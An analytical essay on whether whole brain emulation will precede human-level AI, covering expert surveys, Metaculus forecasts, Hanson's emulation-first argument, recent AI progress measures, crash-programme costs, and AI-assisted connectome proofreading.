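The middle option is also hard to classify. It would clearly cover neuromorphic AI, but it's debatable whether it covers today's language models. Either way, respondents who chose it weren't predicting that emulation would come first.

Answers to another question show how familiar these participants were with emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom asked an open-ended question about what milestone would make respondents expect human-level machine intelligence within five years. Of the 24 answers they list, eight mention emulation, usually of an animal such as a mouse, dog or monkey. The host institute had published the emulation roadmap less than three years earlier, so its conference was likely to attract people who took the idea seriously. Sandberg and Bostrom call the survey an informal poll of a self-selected group and warn that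 some participants had come in groups whose members probably shared views.

### Four groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) is the largest of the three surveys. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they approached 549 people in four groups, and 170 responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

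Respondents then picked the research approaches that "might contribute the most" to developing human-level AI, ticking as many of 17 options as they liked. Overall, 29.0% ticked whole brain emulation, the same share as evolutionary algorithms. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 47.9%.

| Group | Who they were | Responses | Response rate | Ticked emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | Not published |
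| AGI | Participants in two AGI conferences in Oxford, December 2012 | 72 | 65% | 46% |
| EETN | Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | Not published |
| TOP100 | The 100 most cited living authors in AI | 29 | 29% | 0% |
| All | | 170 | 31% | 29.0% |

The two missing shares can be estimated together. The overall figure means that about 49 people ticked emulation, and 46% of the AGI group is 33 people. That leaves about 16 of the 69 respondents in the philosophy and Greek groups, or 23%.

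The AGI group supplied two-thirds of the support for emulation but only 42% of the responses. In that group, 33 of 72 respondents supported emulation, compared with none of the 29 highly cited authors. This gap is far too large to be due to chance, although with only 29 answers, the true share among highly cited authors could still have been as high as about 10%. Müller and Bostrom found no significant difference between the groups on any other approach.

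The AGI group was unusual because its members had just attended conferences at Oxford that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and because their community had discussed emulation for some time. *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon's abstract for the 2011 AGI conference, cites an informal poll at a 2009 workshop where the vast majority thought emulation would be a safer way to reach AGI. People who hope AGI will come through emulation may overestimate the chance that it will. The most cited authors were older, mostly worked on technical AI, and may never have thought about emulation.

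The paper went online again in August 2025 as Müller and Bostrom (2025), *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. Its survey answers date from 2012 and 2013, so citing it as a 2025 survey makes them look more than twelve years newer than they are.

### Why a contribution is not a forecast

The 29% who chose emulation were picking what "might contribute", so the figure doesn't show how many expect emulation to come first. Someone who expects emulation research to reveal useful algorithms for AI developers could tick emulation while being sure that AI will come first. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online study guide, nevertheless presents the figure in answer to the question of which routes people think are most likely.

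The published percentages add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose between four and five options. Emulation received only about 6% of all the choices. That share isn't a probability either, but it shows how much the multiple-answer format inflates the 29%.

Some of the answers are hard to take at face value. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but on the next question only seven said that high-level machine intelligence would never become 50% likely. Unless many of the rest skipped the date question, they either misread the "No method" option or ticked it as a protest. Müller and Bostrom included the question about approaches partly to get respondents thinking about what the goal involves before asking for dates, and they say the particular options are "not of much significance". They found no relevant link between the approaches people chose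 and the dates they gave.

The wording of a question can greatly change a survey's apparent result. Müller and Bostrom report some votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI research. On its first day, 41% of 123 voters said machines would never be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. That same day, only 14% of 110 voters said people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. The questions and some of the voters differed, but someone quoting only one of these results could make the conference seem much more pessimistic or optimistic than the other result would suggest.

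Expertise is another problem, since only three of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents gave biology, physiology or neuroscience as their main discipline, compared with 107 in computer science. The most cited AI authors knew a lot about AI but had no particular reason to know how quickly brain scanning was improving. Emulation enthusiasts knew more about scanning but were more likely to overrate it. The two groups attend different conferences, so the share of respondents who name emulation can range from none to nearly half, depending on which conference the organiser surveys.

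The answers show that around 2012 one part of the AI field took emulation seriously as a possibility, while another barely considered it. They don't give a usable probability that emulation would come first, and they are weak evidence about which methods would work. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets together made today's language models possible, but they ranked fourth, fifth and sixth in Müller and Bostrom's list, behind cognitive science, integrated cognitive architectures, and algorithms from computational neuroscience.

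### The large surveys dropped the subject

Later surveys of AI researchers are much bigger. AI Impacts lists samples of 296 in 2019, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023, with response rates between 15% and 20%. The organisers recruited from the main machine learning conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICML, where hardly anyone presents work on emulation.

The published results cover timing, particular tasks and jobs, and the effects on society. Neither *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports the 2019 survey, nor *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports the 2023 survey, gives a probability that emulation will be the first route to human-level AI.

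Emulation wasn't an option on the form, so the results don't show that the researchers considered it and rejected it. The organisers may have thought the answer obvious, or preferred to limit a short questionnaire to subjects their respondents knew. AI Impacts' surveys define the goal by what unaided machines can do, whatever their design, so an emulation that did every job better and more cheaply than people would arguably qualify. In principle, the surveys' dates therefore apply to whichever route arrives first, although most respondents were probably thinking about the kind of AI they work on.

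Neuroscientists in the 2024 survey were asked when emulation would arrive, but not whether human-level AI would come sooner. So the most recent of these surveys to include emulation as a route to human-level AI closed in May 2013, years before the first large language models.

### The Metaculus question, 2016 to 2025

Metaculus forecasters have been able to predict directly whether emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence since question 372 opened on 6 November 2016. They put the chance at 2% in about September 2024 and at 1% just over a year later.

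| Date | Chance that emulation comes first | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| About September 2024 | 2% | Not shown |
| 22 December 2024 | 1.5% (range 1% to 3%) | 429 |
| 15 September 2025 | 1.3% | 434 |
| 3 October 2025 | 1.3% | 434 |
| 29 October 2025 | 1% | 434 |

The direction makes sense given how quickly AI was improving, but the changes are too small to mean much. Metaculus had 429 forecasters on the question in December 2024, and only five more had joined by the following October, none of them between the last two readings. Some of those counted may have made one forecast in 2016 and never returned. The readings also cover little more than one of the question's ten years, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to the first language models or to anything that happened in 2026.

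A rule change makes the early forecasts hard to compare with the later ones. Until 20 October 2018, the question would have resolved as No if neither technology had appeared by 2060. Metaculus then changed that outcome to Ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance that emulation comes first by 2060, 45% that AI does, and 50% that neither arrives. The right answer for that forecaster was 5% under the old rule but is 5/(5 + 45) = 10% under the new one, although their views haven't changed.

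### How much the 1% is worth

Forecasters on this Metaculus question have little to gain from being careful. If it runs to its closing date of 1 January 2060, someone who joined at age 30 in 2016 will be 73 when the scores come out. An older version of the question's page said that Metaculus averages a forecaster's points over the question's lifetime. If so, leaving a bad forecast in place for one month out of 43 years would affect only about a five-hundredth of the forecaster's score.

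The scores also barely separate one low forecast from another if the answer is No. Metaculus uses logarithmic scoring. On a scale where a forecast of 50% scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100, a forecaster who says 1% scores 98.6 if the answer is No, and one who says 3% scores 95.6. Few people will do much research for three extra points. The penalty for a confident mistake is much larger, since the first forecaster would score about 158 points below the second if the answer were Yes, but anyone who thinks that outcome very unlikely has little reason to worry about it.

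If somebody demonstrates human-level AI in 2030, the question can resolve as No that year, so people who expect AI soon also expect their reward soon. People who think both technologies will take until the 2070s expect the question to resolve as Ambiguous, which would leave everyone unscored. The question therefore appeals most to people who expect early AI, and their forecasts may pull the estimate down.

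Forecasts on a second question were similar. Barnett's *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett* is about a wager over whether emulations will arrive before de novo AGI. In about September 2024, 71 forecasters gave Hanson, who bet on emulations, a 3% chance of winning. Unlike question 372, this question is tied to a bet, but the forecasters themselves have staked nothing on the result. Both questions are on the same site and probably share many forecasters, so the second adds only a little independent support.

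The eventual answer won't tell us much about how good the forecast was. The question will resolve as No 99% of the time if the true chance is 1%, and 95% of the time if it is 5%, so one result is little evidence for either figure over the other. The estimate is best read as "very unlikely, in the opinion of people who follow AI closely", and a forecaster who has good reasons for 3% or 5% shouldn't move to 1% because the site shows it.

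## Testing the argument that emulation comes first against progress in machine learning

Metaculus forecasters give emulation almost no chance of coming first, but Hanson defended the opposite view as recently as 2016. His book *The Age of Em* assumes that emulations ("ems") arrive well before any other human-level AI, and describes an economy in which they do nearly all the work. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, spells out what Hanson's scenario requires. Ems would have to become cheaper than human workers, and the economy would have to adjust to them and stabilize, before anyone built AI by another route, even though some ems would be working on AI.

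### The case for emulation first

Hanson's case compares two dates. He thought ems would probably arrive within about a century, and that human-level AI built by the usual methods would take two to four centuries or longer. Four premises support this order:

- **A clear goal.** Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal, whereas AI lacks "any clear metric of how far we are from success".
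- **No theory of intelligence.** Hanson compares emulation to moving a program to a new computer by writing software that imitates the old machine. A programmer can do that without knowing how the program works.
- **Predictable trends.** Computers and brain scanners had been improving for decades, so forecasters could extrapolate.
- **Slow AI.** Experts told Hanson that in twenty years their fields had covered only a small part of the distance to human ability.

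This position was reasonable at the time. AI had already been through two rounds of excitement and disappointment, and Hanson said he remembered earlier demonstrations that had looked just as impressive for their day.

### Whether the goal is clearer

The goal of emulation has turned out to be less clear than it looked. Researchers still don't know how much detail a brain model needs, so they can't say how far they are from having enough. Sandberg and Bostrom partly anticipated this problem. They borrowed the idea of "falsifiable design" from the computer scientist Nick Szabo, who argued that anyone proposing an untested technology should list its uncertain assumptions and experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. By that standard, emulation has progressed slowly, because the level of detail required is its most important uncertainty and remains unresolved.

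AI still has no agreed measure of the distance left to human level, though it has many measures of progress. Developers turned out not to need a clear endpoint, because they could sell each improvement along the way. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that revenue at the AI company Anthropic was growing at an annualised 8,400%. That rate comes from a short period and can't last, but it helps explain why investors keep funding AI. Emulation has no comparable market, since few customers would buy a partly working emulation of a fly.

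### Copying without understanding

The philosophy paper *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation* presents a cautious version of Hanson's second premise: emulating the brain looks more promising than fully understanding the mind, provided neuroscientists can interpret a connectome without a conceptual breakthrough. That condition may not hold, since functional inference is still unsolved.

Even if the condition holds, it no longer gives emulation an advantage over AI. The engineers who build language models don't have a theory of intelligence either, and both approaches use a very large set of numbers in place of one. For a language model, engineers choose a network design and a training goal, then let a computer adjust the network's internal numbers until its answers improve.

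Schons estimates that a mouse brain model with 10,000 parameters per neuron would have roughly as many parameters as the largest AI models of late 2025, about a trillion. AI companies can set that many by training on existing text and images, while emulation researchers have to measure theirs in living or preserved tissue, or infer them from such measurements. Hanson was right that engineers could produce intelligence without understanding it, but machine learning offered an easier way to do so.

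### Whether the trends are predictable

The premise holds for commodity computing, one of emulation's three requirements. The cost of tracing neurons has fallen much more slowly, and functional inference has no trend to measure because nobody has a working version.

Alstott (2014) argues in *Will We Hit a Wall?* that emulation depends on a network of other technologies, and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of them. Slow progress in any of the others could delay emulation. Suppose emulation needs ten technologies, each with a 90% chance of being ready by 2060. If those chances were independent, the chance of having all ten by then would be 0.9^10, or about 35%. Real technologies often advance together, which would raise the figure, but a forecaster who checks only three of the ten will still be too confident.

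AI now has measurable trends too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. Nobody knows how long that trend will continue, but emulation as a whole has no comparable one.

### The estimate of two to four centuries

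Hanson's estimate for AI came from asking researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in twenty years, compared with the distance to human ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers. In 2012, for instance, Melanie Mitchell, who studies analogical reasoning, put the figure for her subject at 5%, with almost no acceleration. Some attendees at a conference on uncertainty in AI said 5% to 10%. At those rates the whole journey takes

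20 years / 0.10 = 200 years, or 20 years / 0.05 = 400 years.

Only about fifteen people answered, but the assumption of constant speed matters more than the small sample. Suppose a field has 95% of the way to go and is covering 0.25% a year. At a constant speed it needs 380 more years. If its speed doubles every *d* years, the time left is

T = d × log2(1 + 95 × ln 2 / (0.25 × d)).

Doubling every ten years gives 48 years, which from 2012 would end in 2060, and doubling every five years gives 29, which would end in 2041. Respondents had little chance of noticing such a change in advance, because the first twenty years of exponential growth can look nearly flat.

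AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* shows that the method's results depend heavily on the survey used. Extrapolating from Hanson's answers puts human-level AI 372 years away, in 2392. Extrapolating from a larger and more systematic survey, whose respondents reported more acceleration, gives 36 years. AI Impacts also warns that progress in the subfields may be a poor guide to progress towards human-level AI. People might call a system generally intelligent when it had mastered only some of the subfields, and other important subfields might not exist yet.

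The method also assumes that each subfield progresses separately. Translation, question answering and programming had different specialists in 2012, and each might well have needed its own centuries of work. Large language models then improved all three at once with a single approach.

Recent progress is hard to reconcile with Hanson's rates. At 5% to 10% every twenty years, a field should cover about 1% of the distance in three years. In roughly that time, according to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, AI passed a bar exam in March 2023, reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and the gold-medal standard a year later, and was helping to write new proofs in 2025.

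Two broader measures show the same speed of progress. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from more than 40 benchmarks into one score.

| Model | Date | Task length at 50% success (METR) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 125.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 150 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not given here |
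| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | No figure | 167 |

The first two task lengths come from METR's January 2026 table. A correction in March lowered some recent values by up to 20%, and in May METR said its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even so, task length grew more than 250-fold in three years. The index has no natural unit, so its rise doesn't show how much of the distance to human-level AI has been covered. But nobody looking at either measure would now assume constant speed and estimate that human-level AI is centuries away.

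Hanson's estimate for emulation has held up much better than his estimate for AI. In 2016 he expected emulation "within roughly a century", or by about 2116, which is close to the median of 2125 that neuroscientists gave in 2024. But AI has advanced faster than he expected, so his prediction that emulation would come first fails even if emulation arrives on his schedule.

### What Hanson says now

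Hanson has softened his view that emulation will come first, but he still thinks ems will matter. In the book he gave at least a 5% chance, before making any assumptions, that his analysis would be a useful guide to the future. In a later blog post he raised this to 80%. He reasoned that AI would improve gradually through many small innovations, so ems would still find plenty of work whenever they appeared. They might earn only a tenth of the world's income, but he thought that would be enough to make the book relevant.

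This newer claim could be true even if emulation doesn't come first, but only if ems can later compete with AI on the same computers. That is doubtful if a real-time emulation costs thousands of dollars an hour and AI does similar work for a few dollars. Hanson answers that brains are unusually well-integrated software and would take a very long time to match at the tasks they do best. The language models of 2026 have made that harder to defend, though they haven't matched people at everything.

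In a passage quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, Hanson expects a change to a much faster-growing economy sometime in the next few centuries, most likely because of AI, which he says may take the form of brain emulations or perhaps "more alien forms". That is a much weaker claim than that emulation will arrive first. However, Hanson (2026) was still presenting that scenario in *The Age of EM*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes ambitious technologies.

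### How emulation research could help AI win

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to expect AI before emulation even if neuroscience speeds up. In Eth's account of the argument, technology that brings emulation closer will often bring neuromorphic AI closer too. Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser reached a similar conclusion in their 2012 report on a workshop that the Singularity Institute, an AI safety group, ran after its 2011 conference. The participants thought neuromorphic AI was likely to come before emulation. Their best guess was that humanity should not speed up emulation research, mainly because this would, if anything, bring superintelligent machines sooner.

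The argument depends on emulation needing every part to work, from the wiring to the rules by which synapses change, while an AI designer can use whichever part is ready and fill the gaps with ordinary machine learning. Researchers are unlikely to solve all the parts in the same year, so they would probably spend a long time knowing enough to improve AI but not enough to emulate a person.

Emulation researchers may themselves fill gaps in their models by training them, as Lappalainen's team did when it trained its fly model to detect motion. If somebody trained a model based on a map of human cortex until it performed well on reasoning tasks, the result could be a capable system that didn't copy any particular person's brain and would count as neuromorphic AI.

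Some parts of emulation research would help AI much more than others. One person's wiring diagram mostly records what that person inherited and learned, so an AI designer might find little in it to reuse. A rule for how synapses store new information without erasing old memories could be useful in many kinds of AI. Emulation researchers may not find such rules until late, which would delay the benefit to AI. But AI developers could then use them at once, while an emulation project would still have to finish its scan and build the model.

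One objection is that an accurate model of a neuron gets you no closer to an intelligent machine than a transistor gets you to a useful program. The reply is that evolution has already arranged neurons into an intelligent system, and researchers can study how they fit together. Both points seem right, so understanding a complete circuit might be enough even though copying a cell is not.

Eth thinks some research could favour emulation over neuromorphic AI. He argues that neuromorphic AI needs concepts of how the brain works, while emulation needs accurate detail and more computing power. He therefore recommends nanoscale probes that record inside living neurons and synapses, because he doubts emulation can succeed without them. But he also lists such probes among the tools that would help neuroscience produce neuromorphic AI, so it isn't obvious which would gain more.

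So far the spillover into AI has been small, since recent language models were developed with little use of brain scans. This weakens the argument that emulation research would speed up AI, but it doesn't make emulation more likely to come first. AI developers can use any helpful findings about the brain before an emulation is finished, and they have no reason to wait for findings that don't help them.

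### How lopsided the spending is

Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation. If each costs $200,000 a year, an illustrative figure, the field spends less than $100 million a year. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts spending on all basic neuroscience worldwide at about $500 million a year, averaged over twenty years, and most of that funds research other than emulation.

Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year. Much of that is for AI, though some will pay for ordinary cloud computing and other business. The total is more than 7,000 times the illustrative budget for emulation and about 1,450 times the figure for basic neuroscience.

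The ratio of the two budgets doesn't measure the fields' relative speed of progress, because money can't supply a missing idea and large fields waste more on duplicated work. Most of the $725 billion also pays for buildings and chips that serve customers, rather than for research. The budgets are better evidence of how easily each field can fund a promising method once it has one. An AI developer can find a billion dollars to scale it up, while an emulation group has to look for a donor.

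The gap also means that a small part of what those four companies plan to spend would be enough to change emulation's prospects. At $50 billion, which fits Schons's "tens of billions", a human emulation would cost about as much as they plan to spend in 25 days.

### What could reverse the order

Emulation could still come first if human-level AI took much longer than now seems likely. How much longer depends on when emulation arrives. Schons's optimistic date, taken here as 2048, is 22 years away, and the neuroscientists' median estimate is 99 years away.

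| What would have to happen | For how long | Money involved |
|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving on tests but never becomes general | 22 to 99 years | About $16 trillion in capital spending by 2048, at the 2026 rate |
| AI progress stalls | 22 to 99 years | Tens of billions for emulation |
| Governments halt AI but spare neuroscience | 22 to 99 years without a break | Tens of billions for emulation, plus the cost of enforcement and lost AI income |
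| Emulation gets a crash programme | About 13 years if nothing goes wrong | $100 billion or more |

#### Tests that overstate ability

AI does best where a computer can check the answer. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take people years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. METR's measurements also come largely from software, and a person's job includes much that automatic tests can't score.

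This is a good reason not to treat a 16-hour task length as two days of any office job, but a weaker reason to expect emulation first. Emulation would come first only if the gap between test results and general ability lasted until at least the late 2040s, despite thousands of well-paid researchers trying to close it. The gap might last that long if general intelligence needs something that no amount of training supplies. But the brain probably has whatever is missing, and if neuroscientists found it, AI developers could use it too.

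#### A stall

Progress could stop because developers run out of easy ways to improve their models. According to 80,000 Hours, many analysts expected a slowdown after 2025 for this reason. More than two-thirds of the improvement in "reasoning" models had come from letting them run longer on each problem, and developers couldn't repeat that jump without many more chips, which take years to manufacture. Evidence of faster progress accumulated in 2026 instead, but 80,000 Hours still lists four reasons why human-level AI could be a long way off.

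By the usual dating, the two earlier slumps in AI funding lasted about six years each, from 1974 to 1980 and from 1987 to 1993. A third slump of that length would still leave AI in a strong position, since developers would keep their trained models and data centres. AI progress would have to stall for at least three times as long for emulation to come first.

A stall in AI could also slow emulation. If AI stalled because chips stopped getting cheaper, a detailed brain model would stay expensive too. If it stalled because investors lost faith in AI, they might be even less willing to fund a project with no customers and a target date in the 2040s. Emulation would gain most from a stall that affected only AI software and moved some AI researchers and funding into neuroscience.

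#### An enforced halt

An agreement to stop AI development would have to hold everywhere until emulation was finished. Suppose it had the same chance of collapsing each year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 22 years | Chance of lasting 99 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 37% |
| 3% | 51% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

A halt would therefore have at least an even chance of lasting until Schons's optimistic date only if its annual risk of collapse were about 3% or less. That risk would probably rise over time, because better chips and algorithms would make a secret project cheaper.

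The rules would also need careful exceptions for emulation research. Connectome projects use AI to trace neurons, and functional inference would probably depend on it too. A ban on large computing clusters would cover the 20,000 GPUs Schons thinks a human brain model needs. If governments exempted all this work, somebody could use the exemption to build neuromorphic AI, and inspectors might find it hard to distinguish that from emulation.

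A halt to AI development wouldn't provide the money for emulation either. $50 billion over 22 years is about $2.3 billion a year, more than four times the average spending on basic neuroscience. An agreement that stopped AI but left neuroscience funding at its current level would do much less to change which comes first.

### Whether a crash programme could win

In May 2023 about thirty researchers met near Oxford to discuss whether emulation could be sped up enough to matter. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) says this strategy makes sense only if human-level AI isn't extremely close and a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation without creating other dangers. Sandberg, who co-chaired the meeting, gave a talk on emulation and AI whose title listed "Too Little, Too Late" as one possibility.

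Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, gave the boldest answer, arguing that a human upload might be possible within five years and that researchers could scan a brain down to every synapse within one year for less than $100 million. He suggested that transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, might learn to interpret brain structure much as they had learned language.

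Three of those five years have passed without a mouse connectome, let alone a human one. His scanning budget of $100 million also looks far too low. At today's speeds, finishing a human scan in one year would take about 300,000 microscopes, which leaves $333 for each. Faster imaging could greatly reduce the number of microscopes needed, but it would have to arrive before the programme bought its equipment.

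In 2023, David Dalrymple, whose worm forecasts had failed badly, proposed a plan for a scenario in which advanced AI was ten years away. He preferred expansion microscopy with fluorescent labels, which can show the receptors at a synapse. He would combine it with experiments on slices of human brain and on organoids (small clusters of brain tissue grown in a dish), and use AI to fill in missing parameters. The plan addresses functional inference more directly than McIntyre's, but the ten years end in 2033, and no large project has begun.

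Other speakers identified problems that faster scanning wouldn't solve. Randall Koene of the Carboncopies Foundation said researchers need better ways to turn data into a model, because the number of possible parameter settings grows very rapidly with the model's size and small errors add up. Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University warned that neuroscientists lack good computational models of glia. If glia do some of the brain's computing, a programme that modelled only neurons could fail even after spending its whole budget.

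The workshop's winning projects received $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, so it was hardly a test of what money could achieve. A rough schedule gives a better idea. Suppose a programme starts in 2027 with as much money as it can use:

- **2030:** A fly or fish emulation works, at the early end of Schons's range.
- **2034:** A mouse emulation works, after another four years.
- **2039:** The programme finishes a human scan that took five years.
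- **2040:** The model runs and passes its first tests.

Scanning a human brain in five years at today's speeds would take 60,000 microscopes, which would cost between $30 billion and $600 billion. Schons's estimate of about $100 billion for a first human connectome falls within that range. The data for training functional inference might cost up to $5 billion more. A group of governments or large companies could afford this, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025* doesn't expect such a coalition for "about a decade or more".

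Starting the human scan in 2030, before the mouse emulation worked, might save four years, but it would be a large gamble. Slicing a brain destroys it, so if the mouse work later showed that the scan had missed an important molecule, the programme would have to start again with someone else's brain. Hiring would also take time, because such a small field would have to train thousands of new staff, and much of the skill comes from years of laboratory work.

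The schedule assumes that every stage succeeds at the first attempt, so 2040 is an early estimate, not a median. A crash programme would produce an emulation before human-level AI only if every stage did succeed the first time and human-level AI took at least another 14 years. Redwood Research gives almost a 30% chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028, which would leave emulation researchers about two years. They would have a better chance of finishing first if AI development slowed during the programme.

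A longer horizon makes emulation more plausible, but not more likely to come before human-level AI. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale thought the most likely scenario was that somebody would achieve emulation by 2063. Their two main uncertainties were whether engineers would develop tiny probes to record from living brains and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. Such probes might arrive by 2063, but AI developers would have the same amount of time to make progress.

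Schons took up emulation mainly to reduce the risks from advanced AI, hoping that AI models which learned thought and behaviour directly from human brains would share more of our values. He writes that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of this, and he now puts more weight on emulation's uses in medicine and neuroscience, which don't depend on emulation arriving before human-level AI.

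## Estimating how much advanced AI would speed up emulation

If human-level AI arrives first, using it in emulation research might cut the remaining wait for a human emulation from decades to years. The speedup depends on how much of the work is thinking and how much is waiting for chemicals to soak in, neurons to grow and microscopes to scan.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What would still take physical time |
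|---|---|---|
| Tracing and proofreading | Nearly all of it | Only computer time |
| Fitting the model | The search for parameter values | Collecting data that can tell those values apart |
| Designing experiments | The choice of which to run | Growing neurons for one to three months |
| Tissue chemistry | The search for better recipes | Soaking, setting and swelling the tissue |
| Imaging | The design of faster microscopes | Building them and scanning the brain |
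| Animal trials | Interpreting the results | Waiting to see whether an emulation learns normally |

### Tracing and proofreading

AI has already taken over much of this step. PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, divides the images of a piece of brain into short segments of neuron and then joins them. It can make split errors, which leave parts of one neuron separate, and merge errors, which combine parts of different neurons (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026, *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*). To catch bad joins, a neural network trained on thousands of human-checked neurons scores each proposed shape on whether it looks like a real neuron.

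The developers tested PATHFINDER on all the axons (the long fibres that carry a neuron's output) in a block of mouse cortex. They report about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method made. This is where the 84-fold gain in proofreading speed for a mouse brain comes from. Schons gives the speed as 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of one person's work, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would take

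5 × 10^11 / 67,200 = 7.4 million hours,

or about 3,700 years of full-time work. A later result from Google gives nearly the same total. When Januszewski and Rieger added computer-generated neurons to PATHFINDER's training data, errors fell by 4.4%, which they say would save 157 person-years on a mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, the whole job takes 157/0.044, or about 3,600 person-years. Both figures come from the same research programme, so the match supports this reading of the numbers but doesn't independently confirm the claimed gain.

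A human brain is about 2,400 times larger and would take roughly 9 million person-years to proofread. For 1,000 people to finish in a year, proofreading would have to become another 9,000 times faster, which would require about 200 successive improvements of 4.4%.

General-purpose AI models can't yet proofread connectomes well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on decisions that expert proofreaders had already made on mouse and fly tissue. Guessing would score 50%. The two models scored 57–73% without examples and 62–76% after seeing four. Much smaller models did far better after training on more than 500,000 expert decisions. The best scored 95% on split errors and 91% on merge errors, about the same as a network built for the task. When models were trained only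 on a smaller set of mouse and fly examples, the best scores on human tissue were 83% and 77%.

Even 95% accuracy may not be enough. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), who are developing protein barcodes at E11 Bio, report that about 1,500 mouse neurons needed over a million manual corrections. At that rate, a whole mouse brain would need about 47 billion corrections, and a model that got 5% of them wrong would leave more than 2 billion mistakes. Better initial tracing reduces the number of corrections, and an emulation might tolerate some errors, though nobody knows how many.

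Laboratories already accept incomplete maps. According to *Autoproof* (2025), which describes an automated proofreading tool for the fly, checking an entire large map is intractable, so researchers aim for a chosen level of completeness. The tool gained 90% of the value of a guided human workflow at 80% lower cost. But people still do a lot of the checking. A map of the male fruit fly's nervous system, with 166,000 neurons, came out in September 2026, and according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), verifying and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human effort.

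Human-level AI would probably remove this obstacle even without a better tracing method. Nine million person-years is an impossible amount of human labour, but a few million copies of a cheap AI proofreader could do the work in a year or two. They would need only the images, not tissue or a laboratory.

### Fitting models and designing experiments

AI can also help set a brain model's parameters. Newer simulation software calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the model's errors, then adjusts all the parameters together, much as developers train language models. Zanichelli and colleagues think this lets researchers fit models much better. But when different values explain the data equally well, no program can determine which are correct without further experiments.

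According to the 2026 memo on emulation and AI safety, AI could speed up the search for the rules by which synapses change, but only to a limited extent. It could choose fewer and more informative measurements, but each one would still need neurons grown in a dish, which take one to three months to mature. If a million measurements were enough, about 60 microscopes could finish them in a year. Ten billion measurements would take 600,000 microscopes in the same time and cost between $500 billion and $1 trillion.

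Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the wait for neurons to grow. In the benchmark the memo uses, simulating ten seconds of activity in one dendritic spine (a tiny bump on a neuron that receives a synapse) took about 2,400 processor-hours. Learning takes minutes or hours and involves many more kinds of molecule, so the memo's estimate is $20,000 to $2 million per simulated measurement, compared with $30 to $100 for a real one. Very capable AI might save the most time here, if the simulations proved accurate, because better algorithms could lower their price but could not make real neurons mature faster.

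Wiring maps may also reveal more about learning than they have so far. Januszewski and Jain describe a 2026 study in which researchers combined the wiring of part of the elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other information to model how the circuit learns. The study covers one circuit, far less than a whole brain, but it shows that connectomes can help researchers study learning without watching the same synapse change over time.

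### The estimate of at least a year

The memo, an unreviewed forum post, estimates that emulation would take at least about a year after AGI. Its author says the ideas are their own, but that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, helped with the writing and wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the calculations. The memo's inputs therefore need checking.

The main physical task is scanning. The memo starts with the speed Tavakoli and colleagues reached when they imaged mouse tissue with expansion microscopy. At that speed, one microscope running all year would scan 1.35 cubic millimetres, so scanning a human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres in a year would take about 890,000 microscopes. Another microscope, ExA-SPIM, records 946 million voxels a second, 56 times the 17 million in that experiment, which reduces the number needed to the memo's figure of 16,000.

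No existing microscope combines that speed with enough resolution. Zanichelli and colleagues report that ExA-SPIM resolves details 250 nanometres across in tissue swollen fourfold, while Tavakoli's team resolved details of about 20 nanometres. Swelling the tissue 16-fold would bring ExA-SPIM to about 62 nanometres, still three times too coarse. A new lens should narrow the gap, and AI engineers might well close it, but the memo's count holds only if they do. If they built a microscope only ten times as fast as Tavakoli's, the scan would need 89,000 machines.

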